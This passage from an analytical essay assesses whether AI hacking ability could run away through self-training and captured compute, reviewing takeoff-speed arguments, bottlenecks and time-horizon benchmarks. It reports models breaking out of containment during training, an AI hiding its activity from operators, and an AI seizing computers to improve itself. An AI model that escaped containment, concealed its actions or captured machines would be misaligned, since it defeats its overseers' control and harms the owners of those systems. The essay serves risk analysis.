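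Training can recover part of this loss, because it changes what the model does first. With the trained planner, GPT-5.5 solved 47.0% of the tasks on its first attempt, twice its score without the planner. Wei and colleagues also note that an attacker can study a target, build a copy of it, and practise on the copy. This is easy for widely used software. Anyone can download an open-source program and search it for flaws in private. A flaw in that copy is usually present in every other installation of the same version, so the attacker can have a working exploit before approaching the live system.

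A whole organisation is much harder to copy than a piece of software, because the attacker does not know which passwords the staff reuse, how the network is configured or what the security team watches. I therefore expect self-training to improve skill at finding software flaws sooner than skill at moving through a guarded network.

Practice networks could narrow the difference. *RangeFactory* (2026) presents a system that builds them automatically. It takes successful attacks on single flaws, works out which could follow one another, and runs each whole chain to check that it works. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues think such networks suit reinforcement learning because success in them is measurable, but they add that records of complex real attacks are scarce, partly because publishing them raises ethical problems. A simulated network can be only as realistic as its builders' knowledge of real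 ones allows. CTFs have the same weakness. *AgentLSD* (2026) observes that their designers construct them as puzzles instead of taking them from systems in use.

### The supply of practice tasks

A model that keeps improving will exhaust any fixed set of tasks. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in CTF-Dojo, whose 658 puzzles do not change. Xiaomi's models have nearly exhausted CyberGym. If a model solved every task of that kind with probability p = 0.94, the variance of its pass/fail results, p(1 − p), would be less than a quarter of its maximum.

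Real flaws provide a larger supply. OSS-Fuzz, a public project that tests open-source software, has tens of thousands of confirmed cases, and Xiaomi drew its security tasks from them. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes an open system that converts public records of vulnerabilities into tasks with automatic checks. Both sources depend on flaws that somebody has already found. *CyberForge* (2026) instead inserts new flaws into existing programs and confirms that they are real by running the code, so the number of tasks can grow without waiting for people to find more flaws.

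Inserting a flaw is generally easier than finding one, so a model might be able to create problems harder than any it can yet solve. That is probably the best answer to the worry that models will run out of practice problems. But many variations on a familiar flaw teach a model little. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model trained on data it had generated itself, though the data covered reasoning problems rather than hacking. Increasing the data from 5,000 to 20,000 examples clearly helped. Beyond that the gains tapered off, and at 40,000 examples the scores on two of the tests fell, which the paper attributes to repetition and verifier errors.

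### Second and third rounds

None of these hacking experiments shows a second and third round of self-training improving a model as much as the first. Wei and colleagues stopped after one round, and CTF-Dojo and Feyospace-v1 relied on other models' attempts. Xiaomi's reinforcement learning is closer to repeated self-training, because the model keeps learning from its own recent attempts. Its score on a programming test rose from 58.4 to 72.6 as spending increased, but the growth was steady and did not accelerate.

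The most direct evidence comes from a subject other than hacking. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) had a model with 4 billion weights write small programs that rearrange text. The conditions were almost ideal for a runaway: new problems were easy to generate and hard to solve, the verifier was exact, and no stronger model took part. In one sequence of rounds, the share of easier problems that the model solved within eight attempts rose by 6.4 percentage points in the first round and 2.3 in the second. On harder problems, the share rose by 3.2 points and then 3.9, but the difference between those two gains is well within the noise. Across four such sequences, Strozzi found that the gains slowed down.

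On the easier problems, the first round gained 6.4 points and the second gained 2.3, a loop gain of about 0.36. If that ratio held in all later rounds, the total gain would level off at about 10 points. This estimate is rough, partly because scores cannot exceed 100%, which makes later gains look smaller. But that limit does not explain the whole drop. The model started at about 47%, so the first round closed 12% of the gap to a perfect score and the second closed about 5% of the remaining gap.

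Strozzi also found that the trained model solved more problems than the original when each had eight attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 64. Training had made the model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but had slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve. The Princeton group saw a similar loss of variety after ten passes of training on hacking tasks.

Other studies of repeated self-training support the same conclusion. In *Better, Faster* (2026), which used medical questions, two standard methods improved a small model at first but made it worse within five rounds. A new method that collected more of the difficult examples kept improving the model, but by less each round. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) attributes such plateaus to the model's answers becoming less varied,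 which leaves the verifier fewer good ones to select. In some of that paper's experiments, the model also got worse at checking answers. An exact check on a hacking task would not get worse, but the model's answers could still become less varied.

Two studies make a hard ceiling on self-training less likely, though neither shows gains that grow from one round to the next. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that training the verifier as well, and letting it comment on the model's attempts, took a model 30% past the level at which ordinary reinforcement learning had stalled. In ProRL, which Strozzi cites, much longer reinforcement learning on varied tasks let a model solve problems that the original never solved in any number of attempts. Strozzi's own experiment used a small model, adjusted less than 1% of its weights and ran for only a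 few rounds, so it cannot rule out the same result at a larger scale.

On this evidence, the skill loop has a gain below 1, meaning each improvement leads to a smaller one, and a fast climb is much better supported than a runaway. A developer can restart the climb by supplying a larger model, a better verifier or a new kind of task, and each restart may bring a jump as large as the one between Xiaomi's two generations. The pace would then depend on how quickly developers can supply these and how much of that work AI can take over.

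## The argument that growth will stay gradual

People who expect gradual growth can accept the results of the self-training experiments. They agree that practice makes models better at hacking, and many expect a lot more hacking. They argue that weaker systems come first, which gives everybody else time to adjust, and that some steps in hacking and in AI development are slow enough to hold back the rest. If weaker systems come first, a sudden jump is unlikely, but growth could still keep speeding up. Only the slow steps give a reason to think the loop gain will stay below 1.

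### Weaker versions come first

Paul Christiano made the general argument in February 2018. A worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so somebody will build it earlier. He adds that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. By the time one AI can do something dramatic, other people will already have used one nearly as good, and the world will have changed in response. Investors also have a reason to fund the weaker AI first. If it is worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform it, because the investors would earn six months of enormous profits.

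Christiano also proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it doubles within any single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with a little under 3% now, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in economic history.

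Christiano thinks the historical record favours gradual growth, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He is most worried by the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, because a fairly small change in the brain made an enormous difference to what the animal could do. He answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, whereas AI developers aim directly at usefulness. Skills that developers don't aim at can still improve suddenly, and hacking is partly such a skill. The hacking scores of Xiaomi's models rose enormously, although only 4% of the company's reinforcement-learning tasks concerned security.

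Even so, today's AI hacking ability was preceded by many weaker versions. Joshua Saxe, who started the team that tested AI hacking at Meta and has since co-founded a security company, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that two years earlier models could do perhaps half of the first step of an attack. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) reports that in 2025 the company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws, after its AI submitted more than 1,000. Saxe said models can now carry out a whole attack, though not stealthily.

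Smaller incidents came before the Hugging Face break-in too. According to Saxe, OpenAI's models had already broken out of containment a couple of times during training, but had stayed within the company's own systems. OpenAI noticed and thought it had fixed the problem. Christiano correctly predicts that small accidents will come before large ones, but people still have to learn enough from the small ones to prevent the large ones.

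### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing defender of fast takeoff, accepts that weaker versions will exist but expects their effects to be much smaller. He argues that an AI able to hide only 95% of what it was doing would do nothing, because it would expect its operators to catch it, while one able to hide everything would act. This resembles Dai's threshold for seizing computers. Yudkowsky also points to nuclear chain reactions, which behave very differently at multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001, just as a feedback loop does on either side of a gain of 1. The mediocre version may well come first, but perhaps by five days rather than five years.

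Christiano replies that AI will overtake people as a source of progress when it is about as fast as they are. He would expect AI's impact at that point to take something like a year to double, not weeks. The arithmetic of a loop partly supports him. At a gain of 1.01, each improvement is 1% larger than the one before, and the improvements take about 70 turns to double in size. That is almost six years if a turn takes a month, but only ten weeks if it takes a day. Growth can therefore stay gradual after a loop crosses the threshold, if its turns are long and its gain does not keep climbing.

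Growth could still run away after a gradual start. Christiano expects growth to accelerate continuously, and in one exchange with Yudkowsky he imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again after six months and again after another three, which would be a runaway. He argues only that a runaway would begin gradually, so anyone who cites him against any kind of runaway has misread him.

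### Who reaches the easy flaws first

Christiano's argument, applied to software, is that each new model will attack programs that defenders have already checked with the previous one. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. Last year's model can find 600 of them, and this year's can find those and 200 more. If the program's owners fixed all 600, an attacker using the new model can find 200 flaws. If they fixed only 300, the attacker can find 500.

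Patches also accumulate. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* argues that defenders who patch a flaw deny it to attackers permanently, while an attacker who finds one can use it only until someone else finds it too. Over time this should favour defenders, if they install the patches and add new flaws more slowly than they remove old ones.

The best evidence against this hopeful view came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities and turn them into working exploits without expert guidance. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that some of these vulnerabilities were in operating systems and internet infrastructure, where thousands of developers had failed to find them. Decades of human checking had plainly not used up the flaws. But people search much more slowly than models, and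 a developer can run each model over the same code before its successor exists. What Mythos found after people had searched may therefore be a poor guide to what each new model will find after the previous one has searched.

Having fewer flaws left to exploit is also only partly reassuring, because an intruder may need just one. Repairing the easy ones means attackers need more skill to break into the next group of targets, but it doesn't make those break-ins impossible. If the repairs come late, a new model could break into a great many machines very quickly. This would cause rapid harm, but it would contribute to a runaway only if the captured machines then made the attacker better at hacking.

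### One slow step can hold back the rest

Amdahl's law, which describes the limit on how much extra processors can speed up a job, applies to any process in which one part can't go faster. In a hypothetical ten-day hacking operation, AI can speed up eight days of work, such as searching for flaws and writing exploits. The other two days are spent waiting for an employee to open a message, a commander to approve the target, or a slow network. As the AI gets faster, making it another 1% faster saves less and less time, because those two days remain.

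| Speed of the AI's part | Length of the operation | Speed of the whole operation | Gain in overall speed from 1% more AI speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10 days | 1× | 0.80% |
| 2× | 6 days | 1.7× | 0.67% |
| 4× | 4 days | 2.5× | 0.50% |
| 10× | 2.8 days | 3.6× | 0.29% |
| 100× | 2.08 days | 4.8× | 0.04% |
| Instant | 2 days | 5× | none |

However good the AI gets, the operation never runs more than five times as fast. The final column matters more for a runaway because it shows the strength of one link in a loop. That strength equals the share of the remaining time that the AI's part takes up, so it shrinks as the AI improves. If the loop's other links multiply to 1.5, its gain starts at 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which is enough for a runaway. The gain falls to 1 by the time the AI does its part twice as fast, and to 0.43 at ten times. Growth would speed up for a while and then settle down without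 anyone intervening.

Real attacks contain many slow steps. Saxe says a person still has to decide whether to engage each target in many settings. Attackers first break in more often by tricking people than by using exploits, and they have to wait for those people to respond. In the most complex ransomware attacks, attackers spend months moving quietly through a network. Attackers who target physical equipment may need equipment to practise on. Saxe recalls that the United States and Israel set up real centrifuges in the Negev desert to test Stuxnet, the malicious software they used against Iran's nuclear programme.

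Model development also has slow steps. The reinforcement learning that Saxe describes takes weeks, sometimes months, even with thousands of copies of a model running in parallel. Running more copies does not shorten any single attempt. If a task takes a model two days, the developer can run ten thousand attempts at once but must still wait two days to learn which succeeded. As models become more capable and move on to longer tasks, each round of practice may take longer, which would slow the skill loop.

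### Removing the slow steps

Steps that are slow today may not stay slow. If AI could speed up 90% of the ten-day operation, the maximum speedup would rise from five times to ten. At 95% it would be twenty times, and at 99% a hundred, so speeding up the last few slow steps makes the largest difference. People are already working on some of them. Saxe expects armed forces to rethink how they approve targets, because a swarm of agents loses most of its value if each agent has to wait for a human decision. Schneier and his co-authors think attackers could search for new vulnerabilities during an operation instead of months beforehand.

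Automating the slow steps in an attack speeds up attacks but does little for self-improvement, where the delays come from training runs and experiments. A general can stop approving each target individually, but training runs would still need chips. Automating the slow steps would support a runaway only if AI also shortened the work of making better AI.

Amdahl's law limits how soon one operation finishes, not how many can run at once. An attacker with a thousand agents can have a thousand operations waiting for replies at the same time, and if each takes two days, all of them finish in two days. This is a strong reason to expect rapid harm, but it does not support the case for a runaway takeoff, because each round of a feedback loop has to wait for the result of the one before.

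### Defenders have slow steps too

Schneier, Adkins and Evron sketch how defence might catch up, in four overlapping phases that they call speculation:

1. AI makes finding vulnerabilities much easier, so that many more people can do it. The program IDA Pro once did the same for reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished piece of software functions.
2. Companies turn these tools into a routine operation, which the essay calls "VulnOps".
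3. Software makers build the search into development, and AI repairs flaws before the product reaches anyone.
4. Organisations find and repair flaws in software they are already running, including products they bought, without waiting for the vendor.

Hardly any of this is purely technical, because each phase requires organisations to change how they buy and maintain software, which they tend to do slowly. In the last phase, for example, a hospital that repairs a vendor's product has to consider whether the repair is correct, whether it breaks something else, and who is liable if it does.

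The same essay warns of a possible "singularity event for cyber attackers", meaning that attacks could exceed everyone's capacity to handle them. An advantage in speed, scale or scope would be enough for that, even if AI did not improve itself and was no more skilled than a good human hacker.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation that makes no formal findings or recommendations, takes a similar view. It says AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term but may favour defenders in the long term, given sustained investment. AI can help attackers do reconnaissance, find flaws and deceive staff more quickly. Defenders have more difficulty speeding up their work to monitor systems, check alerts and install patches, because it requires several teams to coordinate and a careless change can break something important.

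Bottlenecks can slow defenders more than attackers. Suppose an attack and the response to it each take ten days, and AI can speed up 80% of the attack but only 40% of the response. If AI made those parts instant, the attack would take two days and the response six. The slow human steps that make a runaway less likely would also leave defenders four days behind.

The National Academies cite a precedent from the late 1990s and early 2000s, when people connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. Major break-ins eventually led to safer ways of writing software, a security profession, reporting rules and cyber insurance. Gradualists can take some comfort from this, since the internet survived and its defenders adapted. But the security flaws persisted for a long time, and the National Academies note that the United States now depends far more on computers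 and that AI is spreading faster. They add that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI hacking ability, so institutions may not know how much time they have to adapt. Restricting access to the best models could give them more time, though the National Academies doubt that such limits would last.

### Why there has been no "cyber Pearl Harbor"

For more than twenty years people have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise computer attack with effects on the scale of war. Saxe, who worked as a contractor for American defence and intelligence agencies early in his career, thinks nothing has come close except perhaps Stuxnet. He has no single explanation, and wonders why anyone expected computer attacks to match bombs. One reason they haven't is that physical systems can often be run manually. When Russian hackers cut off power to a couple of hundred thousand Ukrainians, the grid's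 operators switched to manual control and restored power in about four hours.

Saxe also thinks that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. A software maker can run every available AI tool over its code before release, and defenders have used such tools to fix tens of thousands of vulnerabilities. AI could also monitor networks. Even the largest technology companies have only dozens of people investigating suspicious activity, and Saxe imagines tens of thousands of AI agents doing it instead. Attackers still rely mostly on deceiving people and exploiting flaws that are already public.

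That last observation is weaker evidence than it looks. If deception works, attackers have little need for new flaws, so we can infer little from their restraint about what they could do with a good model. Repairing thousands of bugs also does not stop an employee from handing over a password. Saxe himself is cautious about reading much into the criminals' slowness. Ransomware gangs are businesses, and he sees no reason for one in Belarus to adopt AI faster than a big consulting firm does, so they may simply not have got round to it. Computing costs will not hold them back for long, since a machine that fits in a bedroom can already run a model fairly close to the frontier.

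The predictions also failed during a period when every serious operation needed skilled people. Saxe asks what would have happened if Russia had attacked the Ukrainian grid in a hundred places at once, during an invasion, with one operator managing many AI agents. Manual control would then have depended on enough staff being at every site. He puts a substantial probability on attacks that could affect the course of a war.

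He roughly guesses that AI might make criminal hackers three times as productive, as he thinks it has done for software engineers. He estimates that cybercrime has grown by about 10% a year, so if damage rose in step with productivity, the result would be a single increase equal to eleven or twelve years of growth. That increase would not come from a feedback loop.

The economist Robin Hanson, for years Yudkowsky's main opponent on sudden takeoff, suggests in *The Coming Hackastrophe* that software may become much less available for perhaps a few years. Most programs have many security holes because their makers rushed them to market, and they have survived only because the holes took people so much work to find and exploit. AI is removing that protection. If owners responded by taking insecure systems offline, the economic damage could be enormous, but a hacking AI would also have fewer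 machines to capture.

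## How fast hacking ability is rising

Everyone in this dispute expects hacking ability to keep improving, but they disagree about how fast it is improving and whether the pace is increasing. Ordinary test scores measure neither well, because no model can score above 100% and going from 10% to 20% may take more or less new skill than going from 80% to 90%. Researchers therefore often use the time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete and has no built-in maximum.

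### How a time horizon is measured

METR set out the usual method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers collect tasks and find out how long each one takes a skilled person. They then run a model on all of them and fit a curve that shows how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A simple version of the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, s sets how steeply success falls, and h is the 50% time horizon. If h is four hours and s is 1, the model completes half of four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The same model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

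Researchers find the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. METR found that the horizon for software tasks had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. It had risen from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in early 2025. METR trusts the slope more than any single horizon, because a batch of unusually easy or hard tasks moves every model's horizon in the same direction.

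An early study, *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months, but a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Many of the human times were those of the fastest team in a competition. In a discussion of *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason the horizons were so much shorter than METR's. If a typical expert takes three times as long as the winning team, every horizon should be three times longer, but the doubling time stays the same.

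### Two estimates of the doubling time

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes measurements by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI uses self-contained tasks in areas such as web exploitation and reverse engineering. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Each model gets 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that it reads or writes) per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

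In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

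Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, made a separate estimate with the help of ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452* reports 50% horizons for the best models of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, both above the fitted trends.

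Peters's six minutes and Lyptus's 3.2 hours come from different tests and should not be joined into one trend. Joining them would give five doublings between June 2025 and February 2026, or one every seven weeks. Peters's study gave each model a single attempt and used much less reliable human timings than Lyptus's, so a good part of the apparent rise probably comes from the change of test.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, estimates that the Chinese model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. That is one doubling time, so its horizon was roughly half as long as the leaders'. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier ones. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that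 once AI agents could find and confirm flaws in real software without human help, open-weight models could do the same within months. AISI's figures suggest that the lag is shrinking, but even a constant lag would mean a widening skill gap if progress sped up. A model six months behind would have about half the leaders' horizon if horizons doubled every 5.7 months, but less than a third if they doubled every 3.6 months.

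### What more inference compute buys

A horizon depends on how long the model may keep trying. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task. When Lyptus reran the tasks it had failed with ten million, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. The elasticity, meaning the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in tokens, is

e = ln(10.5/3.1) / ln(10/2) ≈ 1.22 / 1.61 ≈ 0.76

Doubling the tokens would then lengthen the horizon by about 69%. A fivefold increase in the token budget produced 1.76 doublings of the horizon, which would take ten months at Lyptus's recent trend. Models therefore need to be compared at the same token budget, or the effect of extra tokens will look like months of progress.

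The true elasticity is probably lower, because Lyptus reran only the failures. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task and extra tokens don't help, a second try after each failure still raises its success rate to 51%. A fair comparison would also rerun the successes, since some were lucky. The 0.76 estimate also covers only one model and one fivefold increase.

Even an elasticity far below 0.76 would matter to the argument about captured compute, because Wei Dai's plan for a sudden jump needs extra compute to improve hacking ability. The invented examples used earlier to test that plan assumed elasticities of 0.1 and 0.25. If 0.76 held across a thousandfold increase in compute, the horizon would grow about 190-fold, but nobody has shown that it holds anywhere near that far. Also, each step in a single long attempt depends on the one before, so an agent given five times as many tokens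 would mostly have to run five times as long, however many chips its operator has captured.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) summarizes AISI's tests of larger token budgets on its cyber ranges. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same amount of progress, and AISI found no plateau. On a 32-step attack, the best run by Opus 4.6 completed 22 steps with 100 million tokens. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, better models raised the average from 1.7 steps to 9.8 in about 18 months.

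AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, and found that recent models gain the most from larger token budgets. A trend measured at 2.5 million tokens therefore probably understates how quickly hacking ability has risen for an attacker who can pay for more.

### Attacks on whole networks

The 32-step attack takes place on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A seven-step attack on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, involves industrial equipment. Both networks were small, the model started with access to them, and nobody was defending them.

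The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones but not Cooling Tower. A later version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ability can therefore rise noticeably between releases, and a chart that gives each model a single date won't show this.

The most striking result came on 1 December 2026, with AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than the earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

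| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI said the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do before in its cyber ranges. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

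A change from no successes to nothing but successes looks like a sudden jump, but a long attack can produce one from modest improvements. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and the model gets past each with probability q, after whatever retries it needs. It completes the attack with probability q³²:

| Chance of getting past each step (q) | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
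| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A model whose success rate per step improves from 90% to 99% goes from almost always failing at a long attack to usually completing it. The practical danger rises just as steeply, since an attacker cares about finishing. But the completion result can't show whether the underlying skill improved suddenly or gradually. Time and cost are more informative. The newer of the two Astra models needed 64% less time and 61% less money than the older one on the same network.

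Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. The network was smaller than most companies', with no cloud systems or real users, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. These limits make the test a weak guide to what a member of the public could do to a guarded company. They matter less for comparing models, because all three were tested on the same network.

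Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the same generation of models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra also found new vulnerabilities in a widely used database and a common browser's JavaScript engine, though the browser test had one important layer of protection turned off. On multi-stage attack scenarios, its average success rate was 59%, up from 27%.

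The improvement was uneven. On short tasks about evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and its predecessor scored 51%. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. If this pattern holds, models are getting better at breaking in much faster than at staying hidden, and a runaway takeoff through captured computers would require both skills.

### The tests are running out of hard tasks

AISI's longest timed task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and completed the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

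The formula shows what goes wrong. Take s = 1 again, and suppose that all we know is how often a model completes 12-hour tasks:

| Success on 12-hour tasks | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12 hours |
| 90% | 27 hours |
| 95% | 57 hours |
| 99% | 297 hours |

As the success rate rises from 95% to 99%, the horizon grows fivefold, although the model fails only four fewer attempts in a hundred. Six tasks with a handful of runs on each are too few to measure a difference that small. A chart of horizons could turn sharply upwards at this point because the test had become too easy to measure the model's ability, which is the false signal Ord warned about.

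On ordinary scores, a test that has become too easy has the opposite effect and hides progress. According to Irregular, the best scores on the Cybench puzzles rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Mythos Preview then solved nearly all of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some people thought GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview, partly because both were close to the maximum on the tests used to compare them and partly because some people were looking at scores from an early version of Mythos Preview. Harder tests of exploit writing showed a large difference between the two models.

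Those tests are also becoming less useful. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in one browser component, but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a larger collection. ExploitGym's makers told Epoch AI that only about 60 to 70% of its flaws allow the required kind of exploit, so there is less room for improvement than there seems to be.

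Finding flaws is harder to track than exploiting them, because Epoch AI knew of no test for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to measure progress. Results on real programs are an imperfect substitute. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's developers had reportedly already run several other AI tools over the code. The result fits the gradualist argument that earlier models will have found the easy flaws, but it is weak evidence of what Mythos Preview could find in less carefully checked code.

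Replacing a test that has become too easy takes time. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for a while, but the Astra models solved it the first time it was used. If horizons double in less than five months, a test that takes that long to build has to be at least twice as hard as seems necessary when work begins.

### From three hours to a month

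How long would it take to get from a horizon of 3.2 hours to one of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work? The horizon has to grow 52-fold:

log₂(167/3.2) ≈ 5.7 doublings

At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, a month-long hacking horizon would arrive in autumn 2028, about 32 months after the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At 3.6 months, METR's November 2026 figure for software tasks, it would take about 21 months and arrive in autumn 2027.

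The token budget matters almost as much as the trend:

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 5.7 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 hours (2 million tokens) | 32.5 months | 26.8 months | 20.5 months |
| 10.5 hours (10 million tokens) | 22.8 months | 18.8 months | 14.4 months |

All these figures assume that the doubling time stays constant, and that month-long tasks differ from three-hour ones only in length. The second assumption is doubtful, because a month-long operation against a real company involves waiting, staying hidden and coping with defenders who change things, none of which appears in short self-contained tasks. It would also be difficult to check, since timing ten experts on a single month-long task would take ten months of skilled work. And a model with a 50% horizon of one month would still fail at half of the month-long tasks.

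The first assumption rules out a runaway from the start. To see what one would look like, suppose the first doubling takes 5.7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches 167 hours after about 26 months instead of 32, and heads for infinity at

5.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 57 months

Some limit would stop it before then. But after two doublings, the accelerating version is only 17 days ahead, a lead far too small to detect with current measurements.

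### Whether the trend shows a runaway

In November, AISI estimated that hacking ability was doubling every 8 months. In February, new data led it to revise that to 4.7 months. Both figures are averages over past periods, so the revision doesn't show that the doubling time fell that much over the winter. The February estimate goes back to late 2024, and most of the period it covers came before November. It therefore implies that hacking ability was already doubling faster than every 8 months when AISI made its November estimate.

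When a trend rests on few models, a single new one can cause a revision of this size. Suppose four models released at months 0, 4, 8 and 12 fit an 8-month doubling time perfectly. Adding a fifth at month 15, with a horizon 3.4 times what the trend predicts, shortens the best-fitting doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI checked for this problem and found that leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The faster pace is therefore probably real, but it is still one pace fitted to the whole period.

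Lyptus has better evidence of acceleration, because its two figures come from the same study. If the doubling time was 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 since 2024, growth must have been slower before 2024. This shows only one change of pace. In a runaway, the doubling time would have to keep falling over the next few years, to perhaps 4 months, then 3, then 2, on tests that still had hard tasks left and with the same token budget. The change also has an obvious explanation other than self-improvement, since developers introduced reasoning models and spent much more on training during those years.

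Mythos Preview might have been the start of a second change. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and placed the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. After a single leap, later models could stay 7 months ahead of the old trend, whereas faster growth would widen the lead. Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, came out in June and was only modestly better, which looks more like a single leap. The Astra results in the autumn suggest faster growth, but they come from different tests, so nobody can yet plot both sets of results on one trend line.

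AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and, according to Thesis9, sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing. This evidence deserves more weight than any single fitted curve, and hacking ability is probably rising faster now than two years ago. But a trend line doesn't account for how many people and chips developers added, so it can't show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining. Epoch AI had a similar problem interpreting discoveries of serious flaws at 21 large organisations, which were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview had just become available to some of them, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using it, so much of the surge may have come from people searching harder.

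If hacking had a powerful feedback loop of its own, hacking ability should rise faster than related skills that lack one, such as software engineering. It mostly hasn't. AISI calculates from METR's results that the horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, slightly faster than AISI's own figure of 4.7 months for hacking. Mythos Preview is a partial exception, because it far exceeded AISI's hacking trend but only shortened the software doubling time from 4.2 months to 4.0. However, one model is weak evidence of a separate loop. The simplest explanation for the similar trends is that general improvements in AI are driving both, in which case any runaway would be more likely to begin in AI development as a whole than in hacking.

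## Whether captured computers could make a model more capable

Even if general progress in AI explains the rise in hacking ability so far, hacking could still add something of its own by supplying computers. This is the compute loop, and its gain is the product of two links. If a 1% rise in hacking ability increases captured compute by m percent (the first link), and 1% more compute raises hacking ability by e percent (the second), the loop gain is

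g = m × e

The loop runs away only if m is at least 1/e.

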